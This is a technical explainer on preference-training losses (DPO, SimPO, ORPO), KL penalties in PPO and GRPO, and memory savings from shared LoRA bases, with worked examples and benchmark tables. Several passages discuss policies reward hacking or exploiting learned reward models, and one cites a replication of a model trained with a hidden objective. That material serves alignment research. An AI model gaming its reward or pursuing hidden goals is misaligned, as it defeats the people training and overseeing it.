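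$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the target margin between the chosen response and the rejected one. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. SimPO's $\beta$ is much larger than DPO's usual 0.1 because it multiplies an average over tokens instead of a sum. For a 20-token response, a $\beta$ of 2 gives each token a weight of 0.1.

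Çağatan and Akgün show where part of this loss comes from. They replace the KL penalty in the reinforcement learning objective with a bonus for entropy, which is the average of $-\log \pi$ over the policy's responses and rewards it for spreading its probability widely. The algebra that leads to DPO then gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses, which leaves a loss based only on the policy's log-probabilities.

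In *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) explain reference-free losses as DPO with a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. Such a model contains no information about what ordinary text looks like, so fluent and meaningless responses start with the same reference probability.

The derivation does not produce the division by length or the margin $\gamma$. Çağatan and Akgün call both empirical additions that stand in for what the reference model does in DPO. Dividing by length replaces the reference model's cancellation of length effects, and the fixed $\gamma$ replaces a margin that varies from pair to pair.

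The division by length is essential. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each part removed in turn and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% |
| SimPO with no margin | 16.8% |
| DPO | 15.1% |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% |

Without the division, the model wrote long, repetitive text. As the margin increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell.

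TRL also offers a version of DPO that divides by length and keeps the reference model. A researcher who finds a difference between DPO and SimPO can use this version to check whether the cause is the missing reference model or the division by length.

### The ORPO loss

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) start from a weakness of SFT. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the chosen ones. The model was learning the general style of the dialogues, which chosen and rejected responses share, and the SFT loss did not penalize the rejected ones.

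ORPO adds that penalty. It first converts the average log-probability back into a probability, then into odds:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

$P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which serves as the probability of a typical token. The loss is

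$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. The second falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their models with 2.7 and 7 billion parameters.

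ORPO uses a ratio of odds instead of a plain ratio of probabilities because the plain ratio can lower the probability of rejected responses too much while the model is still learning the style of the data. DPO can use the plain ratio because it usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT.

### One pair under three losses

Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and the policy gives it a log-probability of −24. The rejected response has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40. The reference model gives them −26 and −40.

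The chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 since the start of training, while the rejected response's is unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0, so DPO ranks the pair correctly and the loss is 0.60.

SimPO compares the averages, −1.2 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 2, the scores are −2.4 and −2.0, so the rejected response scores higher. Subtracting a margin of 1 turns the gap of −0.4 into −1.4, and the loss is 1.62.

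For ORPO, the typical token probabilities are 0.301 and 0.368, and the odds are 0.431 and 0.582. The logarithm of their ratio is −0.30, which gives a penalty of 0.85. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 1.2 + 0.085 = 1.29.

Different methods' losses are on different scales, so comparing their gradients is more useful. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes each token's log-probability up or down.

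| Method | Chosen score | Rejected score | Loss | Push up per chosen token | Push down per rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| SimPO | −2.4 | −2.0 | 1.62 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| ORPO (log odds) | −0.84 | −0.54 | 1.29 | 0.054 | 0.002 |

DPO gives every token equal weight. SimPO gives tokens in the chosen response twice as much weight as those in the rejected response, because the chosen response is half as long. ORPO raises the probability of the chosen tokens about 24 times as strongly as it lowers that of the rejected ones, so at this setting it mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen response, with a mild penalty on the rejected one.

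DPO's implicit reward and average log-probability often rank a pair of responses differently. Meng and colleagues looked at the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly after DPO training. In almost half of them, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability.

They regard this as a flaw in DPO, but whether it is one depends on how the model generates text. Beam search, which builds several candidate responses and keeps the best, often ranks them by average log-probability. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time, so the probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities. In the example, the policy would sample the chosen response $e^{16}$, or about 9 million, times as often as the rejected one, mainly because it is shorter. Neither the sum nor the average of the log-probabilities fully describes the kind of response a sampled model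 tends to write.

### Measured memory and time

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with a standard implementation of DPO by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs. SimPO reduced running time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10%.

The 20% agrees with a rough count of the computation. If a forward pass takes one unit, a backward pass takes about two, and gradient checkpointing adds one more for recomputing activations. Training the policy then takes four units and running the reference model takes one, or a fifth of the total. Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO cuts the forward passes per pair from four to two, but the total computation falls by much less than half because the backward passes remain.

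Li, Xia and colleagues give the peak memory in gigabytes.

| Method | Peak memory per GPU | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77 GB | 8 H100s |
| SimPO | 69 GB | 8 H100s |
| LMPO | 69 GB | 4 A100s |

LMPO is their own reference-free method. The first two rows probably come from Meng and colleagues' experiment, since Li, Xia and colleagues ran all their training on four A100s. If so, the table is not independent evidence of the 10% saving. It also does not show that LMPO needs less memory than SimPO, because the two were measured on different numbers of GPUs.

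The 8 GB saved per GPU is more than the 2 GB that each of eight GPUs would need for its share of a 16-bit reference model. The other 6 GB may come from temporary data, such as the reference model's logits, or from a different sharding setup.

In a footnote, Meng and colleagues concede that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if the trainer ran the reference model separately from the optimization, though they say this is not standard practice. Someone choosing SimPO only to save memory can therefore get the same saving with DPO by changing a setting.

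| Method | Model states at 8 billion parameters | Reference passes in three epochs | Reference term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 144 GB | 3 | yes |
| DPO with an 8-bit reference model | 136 GB | 3 | yes, slightly rounded |
| DPO with stored log-probabilities | 128 GB | 1, before training | yes |
| SimPO or ORPO | 128 GB | 0 | no |

By the same rough count, three epochs (passes over the dataset) take 15 units of computation with standard DPO, 13 with stored log-probabilities and 12 with SimPO. For a single epoch, storing the log-probabilities saves memory but no computation.

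### SimPO's results on chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues tested each method on two model families in two settings. In the Base setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on dialogues and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In the Instruct setting, they started from a released chat model, which wrote five responses to each prompt. A small ranking model picked the best and worst as the preference pair. The data are therefore close to what the policy itself would write. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

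| Starting model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 15.1% / 10.4% | 14.7% / 7.0% | 21.5% / 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 26.8% / 16.3% | 24.5% / 20.8% | 32.1% / 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Base | 18.2% / 15.9% | 12.2% / 10.8% | 22.0% / 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 40.3% / 32.6% | 28.5% / 25.8% | 44.7% / 33.8% |

SimPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench, a third benchmark with only 80 questions.

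Li, Xia and colleagues had trouble reproducing SimPO's results, and note that other users of its code had reported the same problem. When they retrained the Mistral Base model with SimPO, it scored 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2 instead of the published 21.5%, which reduces SimPO's lead over the published DPO score from 6.4 to 2.6 points. The released Llama 3 models came closer to their published AlpacaEval scores, at 21.6% and 43.9%. SimPO's advantage on this benchmark seems real, but its size varies between runs.

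Chat win rates are also a poor guide to other behavior. Li, Xia and colleagues report that SimPO scored 6.6 points lower than DPO with Mistral Base and 5.9 points higher with Llama 3 Base on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On grade-school math, the two methods were within a point of each other with three models, but SimPO scored 7 points lower with Llama 3 Base. These are single runs on general benchmarks, and they don't measure SimPO's effect on a model's values.

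SimPO's chat results also don't directly show whether it can replace PPO. Meng and colleagues note that other researchers had compared DPO with PPO, and they leave comparing SimPO with PPO to future work.

### Drift without a reference term

Meng and colleagues warn that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, where the policy reaches a low loss while its output degenerates, because nothing in the loss ties the policy to a reference model. They saw no such collapse in well-tuned runs, and the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They attribute this to low learning rates, varied preference data and the robustness of pretrained models. However, they measured the divergence on held-out chosen responses, so the result doesn't show how far the policy had moved on text it generated.

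An extreme version of the example pair shows what could go wrong. Suppose the average log-probabilities fall to −3 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. The typical token in the chosen response would then have a probability of only 5%, down from 30%.

| Method | Loss before | Loss after both responses become less likely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.60 | less than 0.00001 |
| SimPO | 1.62 | 0.05 |
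| ORPO | 1.29 | 3.01 |

The SimPO and DPO losses both improve during this kind of degeneration, so DPO's reference term does not prevent it. ORPO prevents it through its SFT term, which ties the policy to the chosen responses in the dataset, whereas PPO's KL penalty ties the policy to an earlier model.

The fall in log-probabilities does occur in milder form. In Li, Xia and colleagues' training curves for the Llama 3 Base model, SimPO lowered the log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. LMPO adds a term that slows this decline, but its AlpacaEval scores on the two Llama 3 models were within 0.3 points of SimPO's, so slowing the decline made little difference there.

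Meng and colleagues found no single best distance from the starting model. For the Mistral Base model, a smaller $\beta$ gave better chat scores despite a higher KL divergence. In some other settings, including Llama 3 Instruct, a $\beta$ as high as 10 worked better. They suggest staying close to a weak reference model may not help.

### ORPO against PPO and DPO on small models

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with PPO by training OPT models, a family of small open language models, on two preference datasets. PPO and DPO started from a model trained with one epoch of SFT on the chosen responses. PPO used a 350-million-parameter reward model for training, and a separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward model judged the results. The table shows ORPO's win rate against each alternative.

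| Dataset | Model size | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 125 million | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 350 million | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 1.3 billion | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 125 million | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 350 million | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3 billion | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

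ORPO beat PPO every time, but this PPO model was probably a weak baseline. Its responses had unusually low scores, which Hong and colleagues attribute to PPO's instability and to the mismatch between the reward model used to train it and the one used to score it. Xu and colleagues showed with programming problems that a poorly tuned PPO model can perform worse than the model it started from.

ORPO did better against DPO as the models grew, but that trend did not continue in Meng and colleagues' tests at 7 and 8 billion parameters, where ORPO scored below DPO in seven of eight comparisons. They started ORPO from SFT models, which gave better results than starting from pretrained ones.

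Hong and colleagues report much better results for ORPO on larger models, but those comparisons are less controlled. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained with ORPO won 81.3% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat of the same size, trained with RLHF on different data, won 71.3%. Hong and colleagues also tried SFT followed by DPO on Llama 2, but could not evaluate the resulting model's output.

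They also measured how varied the responses were. Each model wrote five responses to each of 160 prompts. They then used an embedding model to turn each response into a vector and computed the similarity between pairs, where higher similarity means less variety.

| Model and method | Similarity between responses to the same prompt | Similarity between responses to different prompts |
|---|---|---|
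| Phi-2, DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama 2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

ORPO models gave more similar answers when given the same prompt repeatedly, and more distinct answers to different prompts. The Phi-2 rows are more reliable, given the problem with the Llama 2 DPO run. The measurement did not include PPO.

This matters for experiments that look for rare behavior by sampling many responses to one prompt. If a model's responses are nearly identical, a hundred samples give little more information than a few, and a behavior that would appear in one out of fifty responses from a DPO-trained model may not appear at all.

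### The SimPO objective in online training

Since SimPO corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, Çağatan and Akgün asked whether that objective also works online. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using RLOO and a learned reward model. One set of runs had the usual KL penalty. In the other, they replaced it with an entropy bonus averaged over the length of the response:

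$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well for training with the KL penalty, all three models quickly over-optimized the reward model, whatever the size of the bonus. Lower learning rates helped only some of the models.

| Model size | Entropy bonus at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus at lower learning rates |
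|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | over-optimized | stable and better than SFT |
| 2.8 billion | over-optimized | over-optimized, never better than SFT |
| 6.9 billion | over-optimized | stable |

The 1-billion-parameter runs did about as well without the bonus, so it was not what kept them stable. In the runs that went wrong, entropy rose as the policy exploited the reward model. With the KL penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model stayed stable at a learning rate ten to twenty times higher.

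Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the two terms respond to drift. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy's own probabilities. If the policy comes to favor a strange 50-token response, raising its log-probability from −200 to −60, the KL penalty rises from 0 to 7 points with $\beta$ at 0.05. The entropy bonus falls from 0.2 to 0.06 points, just as it would for an ordinary response with the same probabilities.

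Two further tests support this explanation. Tightening PPO's clipping range to 0.0001 did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from over-optimizing, so large individual updates were not the only cause. Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that it rewarded low entropy, stabilized the 1-billion-parameter model at the higher learning rate but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

The experiment covers one task, with one run per setting. The middle-sized model was the least stable, which could be chance.

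Offline training avoids the problem because the policy learns only from responses already in the dataset. Çağatan and Akgün also found that the reference model's margins stayed in a fairly narrow range while they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO, so a fixed margin like SimPO's can largely replace them. But SimPO's success offline does not show that online reinforcement learning is safe without a reference model.

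### GRPO without a KL penalty

According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, leaving out the KL penalty has become common practice, and TRL sets the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0 by default because several studies found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO. When $\beta$ is 0, the trainer loads no reference model, which saves memory and time, according to the *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* of Unsloth, another training library.

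With the penalty on, GRPO usually estimates the KL divergence at each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and it is never negative.

The original GRPO adds this estimate to the loss, whereas PPO subtracts its penalty from the reward. PPO's advantages add up later rewards, so a token that leads the response into unusual text also receives part of the penalty for the text that follows. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that penalizing each token separately in the loss misses the divergence that a token causes later. The same $\beta$ can therefore constrain GRPO and PPO differently.

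The studies that Hugging Face cites concern reasoning models, for which a program can often check the answers. If the checker is accurate, a policy that earns more reward is giving more correct answers, even if it has drifted far from its starting point. With a learned reward model, the same drift can lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. The evidence for dropping the penalty in reasoning tasks therefore does not apply to training on human preferences.

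Removing the KL penalty can make training fail even when the reward is exact. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its error rose during training. Those models started from random weights, and the penalty compared the policy with the version that had just generated the samples, so it limited the size of each update rather than holding the policy near a supervised model. The paper's language-model experiments on grade-school math kept a small KL penalty of 0.001.

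Replacing PPO with GRPO to save memory removes the critic, and TRL's default setting also removes the reference model. If the policy then exploits a learned reward model more than it would under PPO, the missing KL penalty may be the reason. Hugging Face notes that TRL records the KL divergence only when $\beta$ is not zero, so a default run gives no measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model. A researcher can still get one by saving responses from several checkpoints and running the original model on them after training, when its 16 GB no longer has to fit in memory alongside the policy.

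## Fitting several roles into one copy of the weights

In full training, a trained copy of a model takes eight times as much memory as a frozen one, which is why the critic accounts for most of the extra memory PPO needs. LoRA freezes the large model and trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The frozen weights then take up most of the memory, and because they never change, several roles can share one copy.

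### How LoRA changes the ledger

Most of a language model's parameters are in large weight matrices. For a frozen matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, LoRA replaces $W$ in the computation with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ normally starts at zero, the policy is at first identical to the frozen base model.

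A rank-64 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 524,288 weights, about 3% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Adapters of that rank on every linear layer of Llama 3 8B have 168 million weights in total. At 16 bytes per trained weight, they take 2.7 GB, compared with 128 GB when the whole model is trained.

A method that keeps $C$ copies of a base with $N$ parameters and trains $T$ adapters with $n$ parameters each needs

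$$M = 2\,C\,N + 16\,T\,n$$

bytes for its model states. An extra role costs 2 bytes per parameter if it has its own copy of the base, and almost nothing if it shares one. The table uses 8-billion-parameter models and rank-64 adapters.

| Method | Full training | LoRA, one base per role | LoRA, one base for all roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 288 GB | 69 GB | 21 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | 160 GB | 51 GB | 19 GB |
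| DPO | 144 GB | 35 GB | 19 GB |
| SimPO or ORPO | 128 GB | 19 GB | 19 GB |

When each role has its own copy of the base model, memory is nearly proportional to the number of models, in the ratio 3.7:1.9:1 for PPO, DPO and SimPO. Sharing one copy removes almost all of the difference. Activations still take up memory, since gradients must pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters.

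### Switching the adapter off

With LoRA, the policy and the reference model differ only in the adapter. A DPO trainer can get both sets of log-probabilities from one copy of the weights by running each pair through the model twice, first with the adapter on, then with it off and without gradients. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* documentation gives DPO as an example of this use. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* does the same for GRPO's KL penalty.

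SimPO has no memory advantage over DPO when DPO computes its reference log-probabilities by switching the adapter off. Storing those log-probabilities in advance also removes the advantage, but only for a fixed dataset. Switching the adapter off also works for streaming data and for responses that the policy has just generated.

The reference pass still takes time. LoRA computes no gradients for the frozen weights, so a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass instead of twice as much. With gradient checkpointing, training the policy takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and the reference pass adds one more. SimPO skips the reference pass, which saves roughly a quarter of the total.

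In TRL, a user gets the memory saving by not supplying a reference model. Hugging Face notes that the DPO trainer uses any reference model the user supplies, which means loading a second base. Sharing the base makes Hugging Face's 8-bit option for the reference model unnecessary. With adapters, the shared reference also has to stay fixed during training, because TRL's option to update the reference requires a separate model.

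### Hydra-RLHF

In 2023, Santacroce and colleagues extended this idea to all four PPO roles with a method called Hydra-RLHF. It works as follows:

1. They fine-tune one model with two output layers, called heads. One predicts the next token and the other gives a reward score. The loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus the reward model's loss on the pair, usually multiplied by 0.1.
2. They freeze this model and add two adapters, one for the policy and one for the critic.
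3. With the policy's adapter on, the model writes responses.
4. With the critic's adapter on, it predicts the reward for those responses.
5. With both adapters off, a single pass gives the reference log-probabilities from one head and the reward from the other.
6. The trainer computes the advantages and updates the two adapters.

The joint training in step 1 requires preference pairs, so an ordinary SFT dataset is not enough. If the dataset contains rankings of several responses, only pairs that include the best response are suitable, because the model would otherwise learn to imitate inferior ones.

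Santacroce and colleagues measured memory per GPU with Llama 7B on eight 80 GB GPUs. LoRA-PPO gives each role its own copy of the base model. Joined Hydra-PPO uses one adapter for both the policy and the critic.

| Method | Responses per batch on each GPU | Models | Activations | Total | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB | not measured |
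| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.3 GB | 51.4 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 |

Full PPO did not fit on the available hardware, so its figures are scaled up from a run with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Hydra-PPO uses slightly more total memory than LoRA-PPO because it uses the memory it saves to run a larger batch, which cuts the time per response by 65%.

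The model figures agree with the ledger if they are in GiB. Llama 7B's 6.7 billion weights take 13.5 GB, and two rank-128 adapters add 3.5 GB with the optimizer data split across eight GPUs. Hydra-PPO, with one copy of the base model, therefore takes 17.0 GB, or 15.8 GiB. With four copies, the total is 53.5 GiB.

This setup also helps explain why Santacroce and colleagues say PPO needs more than three times the memory of SFT, even though its model states are only 2.25 times as large. If eight GPUs divide only the optimizer data, each holds 2 + 2 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes per trained parameter and 2 bytes per frozen one. PPO then needs 15 bytes per parameter and SFT needs 5.5, a ratio of 2.7. Their totals also include activations and other temporary data, which make up about half of the 220 GB. The exact ratio can't be calculated from their memory table because it has no row for SFT.

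### Hydra-PPO's win rates

Santacroce and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the responses and calculated how often each method would beat the others. The 7-billion-parameter figures are averages over four datasets, and the 1.3-billion-parameter figures are averages over two.

| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| LoRA-PPO, starting from SFT | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Joint fine-tuning with two heads | 48.5% | 43.5% |
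| Hydra-PPO, starting from joint fine-tuning | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Joined Hydra-PPO, starting from joint fine-tuning | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Hydra-PPO beat LoRA-PPO at 7 billion parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion. The reversal seems to come from the joint fine-tuning. At 1.3 billion parameters, the jointly fine-tuned model was 5.6 points behind SFT before PPO, but Hydra-PPO then improved on it by 8.8 points, compared with 7.0 at the larger size. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small model lacks the capacity to be both a language model and a reward model.

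At 7 billion parameters, the two-headed model also ranked pairs more accurately than a separate reward model, with 85.5% correct on one dataset compared with 76.8%. This higher accuracy may account for much of Hydra-PPO's lead.

Using one adapter for both the policy and the critic (Joined Hydra-PPO) saved only another 1.6 GB and made training highly unstable. On StackExchange questions, even the reward model scored the starting model's answers higher than Joined Hydra-PPO's, 54.0% to 45.6%. Hydra-PPO beat its starting model 89.0% to 11.0% in the same kind of comparison. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that combining the two roles worsened PPO's usual instability.

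The joined design is still in use. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes PPO on a Mistral model whose policy and critic share one set of rank-16 adapters, with a small value head for the critic's predictions. If training is unstable in such a setup, it makes sense to try separate adapters before attributing the problem to PPO.

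A less demanding version avoids the joint fine-tuning by using two bases, one shared by the policy and reference model and the other by the critic and reward model. At 8 billion parameters with rank-64 adapters, this takes 37 GB. The reward model can then be trained in the ordinary way, as long as the critic starts from its weights.

### Stacked adapters

Switching off every adapter gives the right reference model only if preference training started from the base model. Suppose a researcher trains one adapter with SFT, then adds another for DPO. The reference model should be the base plus the SFT adapter, so the trainer should switch off only the DPO adapter.

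If it switches off both, the reference is the model before SFT. The implicit rewards then include everything the SFT adapter changed, and the loss no longer starts at 0.693 for each pair. In PPO or GRPO, the KL penalty would push the policy to unlearn the SFT behavior. This alone could lead to the wrong conclusion in an experiment on whether a trained-in behavior survives preference training.

PyTorch's function goes through the whole model and disables every adapter it finds, so it is unsuitable for a stack without changes. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer supports two alternatives:

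- **Continue training the existing adapter.** When the KL penalty is on, the trainer first makes a frozen copy of the adapter to serve as the reference. At rank 64 on an 8-billion-parameter model, the copy takes 0.3 GB in 16 bits.
- **Merge the old adapter into the base before adding a new one.** The merged model becomes the reference. If the user passes a model with an adapter and also asks for a new one, the trainer stops with an error and recommends merging first.

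Merging can lose information if the base uses a low-precision format. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) explains that rounding the merged weights erases any change smaller than half the gap between neighboring values. In FP8, a common 8-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.125, so adding 0.05 to a weight of 1 has no effect. Merging into 16-bit weights before quantizing doesn't avoid this, because the later rounding can erase the same changes.

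### A 70-billion-parameter example

The savings are largest for models that a small group could not otherwise train. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce a model with a hidden objective. The base weights take 140 GB at 16 bits. Rank-256 adapters on every linear layer have about 3.3 billion parameters in total, which take 53 GB in training.

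| Setup at 70 billion parameters | Model states |
|---|---|
| Full PPO | 2,520 GB |
| Full DPO | 1,260 GB |
| LoRA-PPO with four bases | 666 GB |
| PPO with one base and two adapters | 246 GB |
| DPO or SimPO with one base and one adapter | 193 GB |

Full PPO would need at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB each for its model states alone. With one shared base, DPO needs three of these GPUs, which leaves 47 GB for activations and logits, and PPO needs four.

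At this size, the adapter's rank matters too. A rank-16 adapter would take 3.3 GB instead of 53 GB, reducing the DPO total to 143 GB. The second adapter that PPO needs for its critic would then add very little memory.

### Quantized base weights

A frozen base can also use fewer bits per weight. QLoRA keeps the base in a 4-bit format and trains an adapter in higher precision. *QeRL* (2025) reports that 4-bit formats shrink 7- and 14-billion-parameter models to 25% to 30% of their 16-bit size. At that ratio, an 8-billion-parameter model would take 4 to 5 GB instead of 16. A 70-billion-parameter base would take 35 to 42 GB and fit on one 80 GB GPU with a rank-64 adapter.

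The effect on speed depends on the format. In reinforcement learning on a single H100, QLoRA ran at 0.7 to 0.8 times the speed of LoRA with a 16-bit base, because its format slows text generation. QeRL, which uses a newer 4-bit format that speeds up generation, ran at 1.2 to 1.5 times the speed of 16-bit LoRA.

An earlier version of Hugging Face's documentation describes running PPO with two adapters on one 8-bit or 4-bit base model, one for the policy and one for the reward model. The reward adapter must be trained on the same base model.

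Quantizing every role together gives the policy and the reference the same initial rounding errors, so the comparison between them stays consistent. Quantizing only the reference makes the two differ before training starts. If rounding lowers the reference's log-probability for a response by 2, the log-ratio between the policy and the reference starts at 2 instead of 0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO then starts with an implicit reward of 0.2 for that response.

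### Sharing weights with the inference engine

Online methods need a copy of the policy for generation, which adds 16 GB at 8 billion parameters. Adapters make that copy unnecessary too, because the generation engine and the trainer can use the same base. If the policy, reference and engine share one base, GRPO with a separate reward model needs about 52 GB, including 17 GB for the KV cache. The same setup with full training needs 193 GB.

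Tran and Yu built such a system for GRPO with a checking program. The trainer computes directly on the engine's FP8 weights and sends the engine only the adapter after each step. This let them train a 27-billion-parameter model, whose 16-bit weights alone take 50 GiB, on one 48 GB GPU, with the trainer's copy held in main memory during generation. The model reached 60.8% on two math benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for 16-bit training on two larger GPUs.

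Low precision can change what the policy learns, because the engine that generates the responses may assign slightly different probabilities from the trainer. With a 9-billion-parameter model, Tran and Yu found that training with uncorrected FP8 generation ended 4.9 points below 16-bit training on math. Weighting each token by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's, capped at 2, brought the results within 0.6 points of 16-bit training. Keeping the engine's activations in 16 bits did too, but took 1.35 times as many GPU-hours on an H100 as the weighted version. Math scores don't show whether the mismatch affects behavior such as sycophancy.

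Other recent systems share one base model among many policies. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), a population of teacher adapters writes problems for student adapters to solve, and each extra member takes tens of megabytes. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an experimental way to train several adapters at once, each with its own dataset, reward and optimizer state. An alignment researcher could use this design to train the same base on several reward functions without loading a separate copy for each.

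### Offloading and loading roles in turn

PPO uses its models at different times, so a trainer can keep the idle ones in the computer's main memory. At an assumed transfer speed of 25 GB per second, loading an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a reference model of the same size takes 1.3 seconds per batch. The trainer does not have to copy them back because their weights never change.

Loading the trained roles one at a time saves more memory but takes longer. The peak for model states falls from 288 to 128 GB, the same as for SimPO. In full training, the policy and critic each have 112 GB of weights and optimizer data to move once the trainer has discarded the gradients. If each round moves the policy out, the critic in, the critic out and the policy back, the transfers total 448 GB, plus 32 GB for the frozen models, and take about 19 seconds over one connection. Two GPUs with separate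 connections could halve the time.

Tran and Yu measured the overhead of offloading for the 27-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB H100, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

| Engine's copy | Trainer's copy | Seconds per step | Main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit, offloaded during generation | 659 | 160 GiB |
| FP8 | 16-bit, offloaded during generation | 421 | 126 GiB |
| FP8 | FP8, offloaded during generation | 418 | 94 GiB |
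| FP8 | shared with the engine | 422 | 9 GiB |

Offloading added almost no time here, because generation took several minutes per step and a transfer takes seconds. The shared copy was no faster than the offloaded ones, but it needed far less main memory. FP8 weights helped mainly by leaving room for a KV cache almost three times as large, so the engine could generate more responses at once.

Two FP8 copies did not fit on the GPU. Sharing one copy can also be slow if the cache stays on the GPU during training, as it does when vLLM's sleep mode is off. For a 9-billion-parameter model on a 48 GB GPU, each step took 2,216 seconds with one shared 16-bit copy and a permanent cache, compared with 1,314 seconds when offloading the trainer's 16-bit copy.

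### PPO with LoRA and no KL penalty

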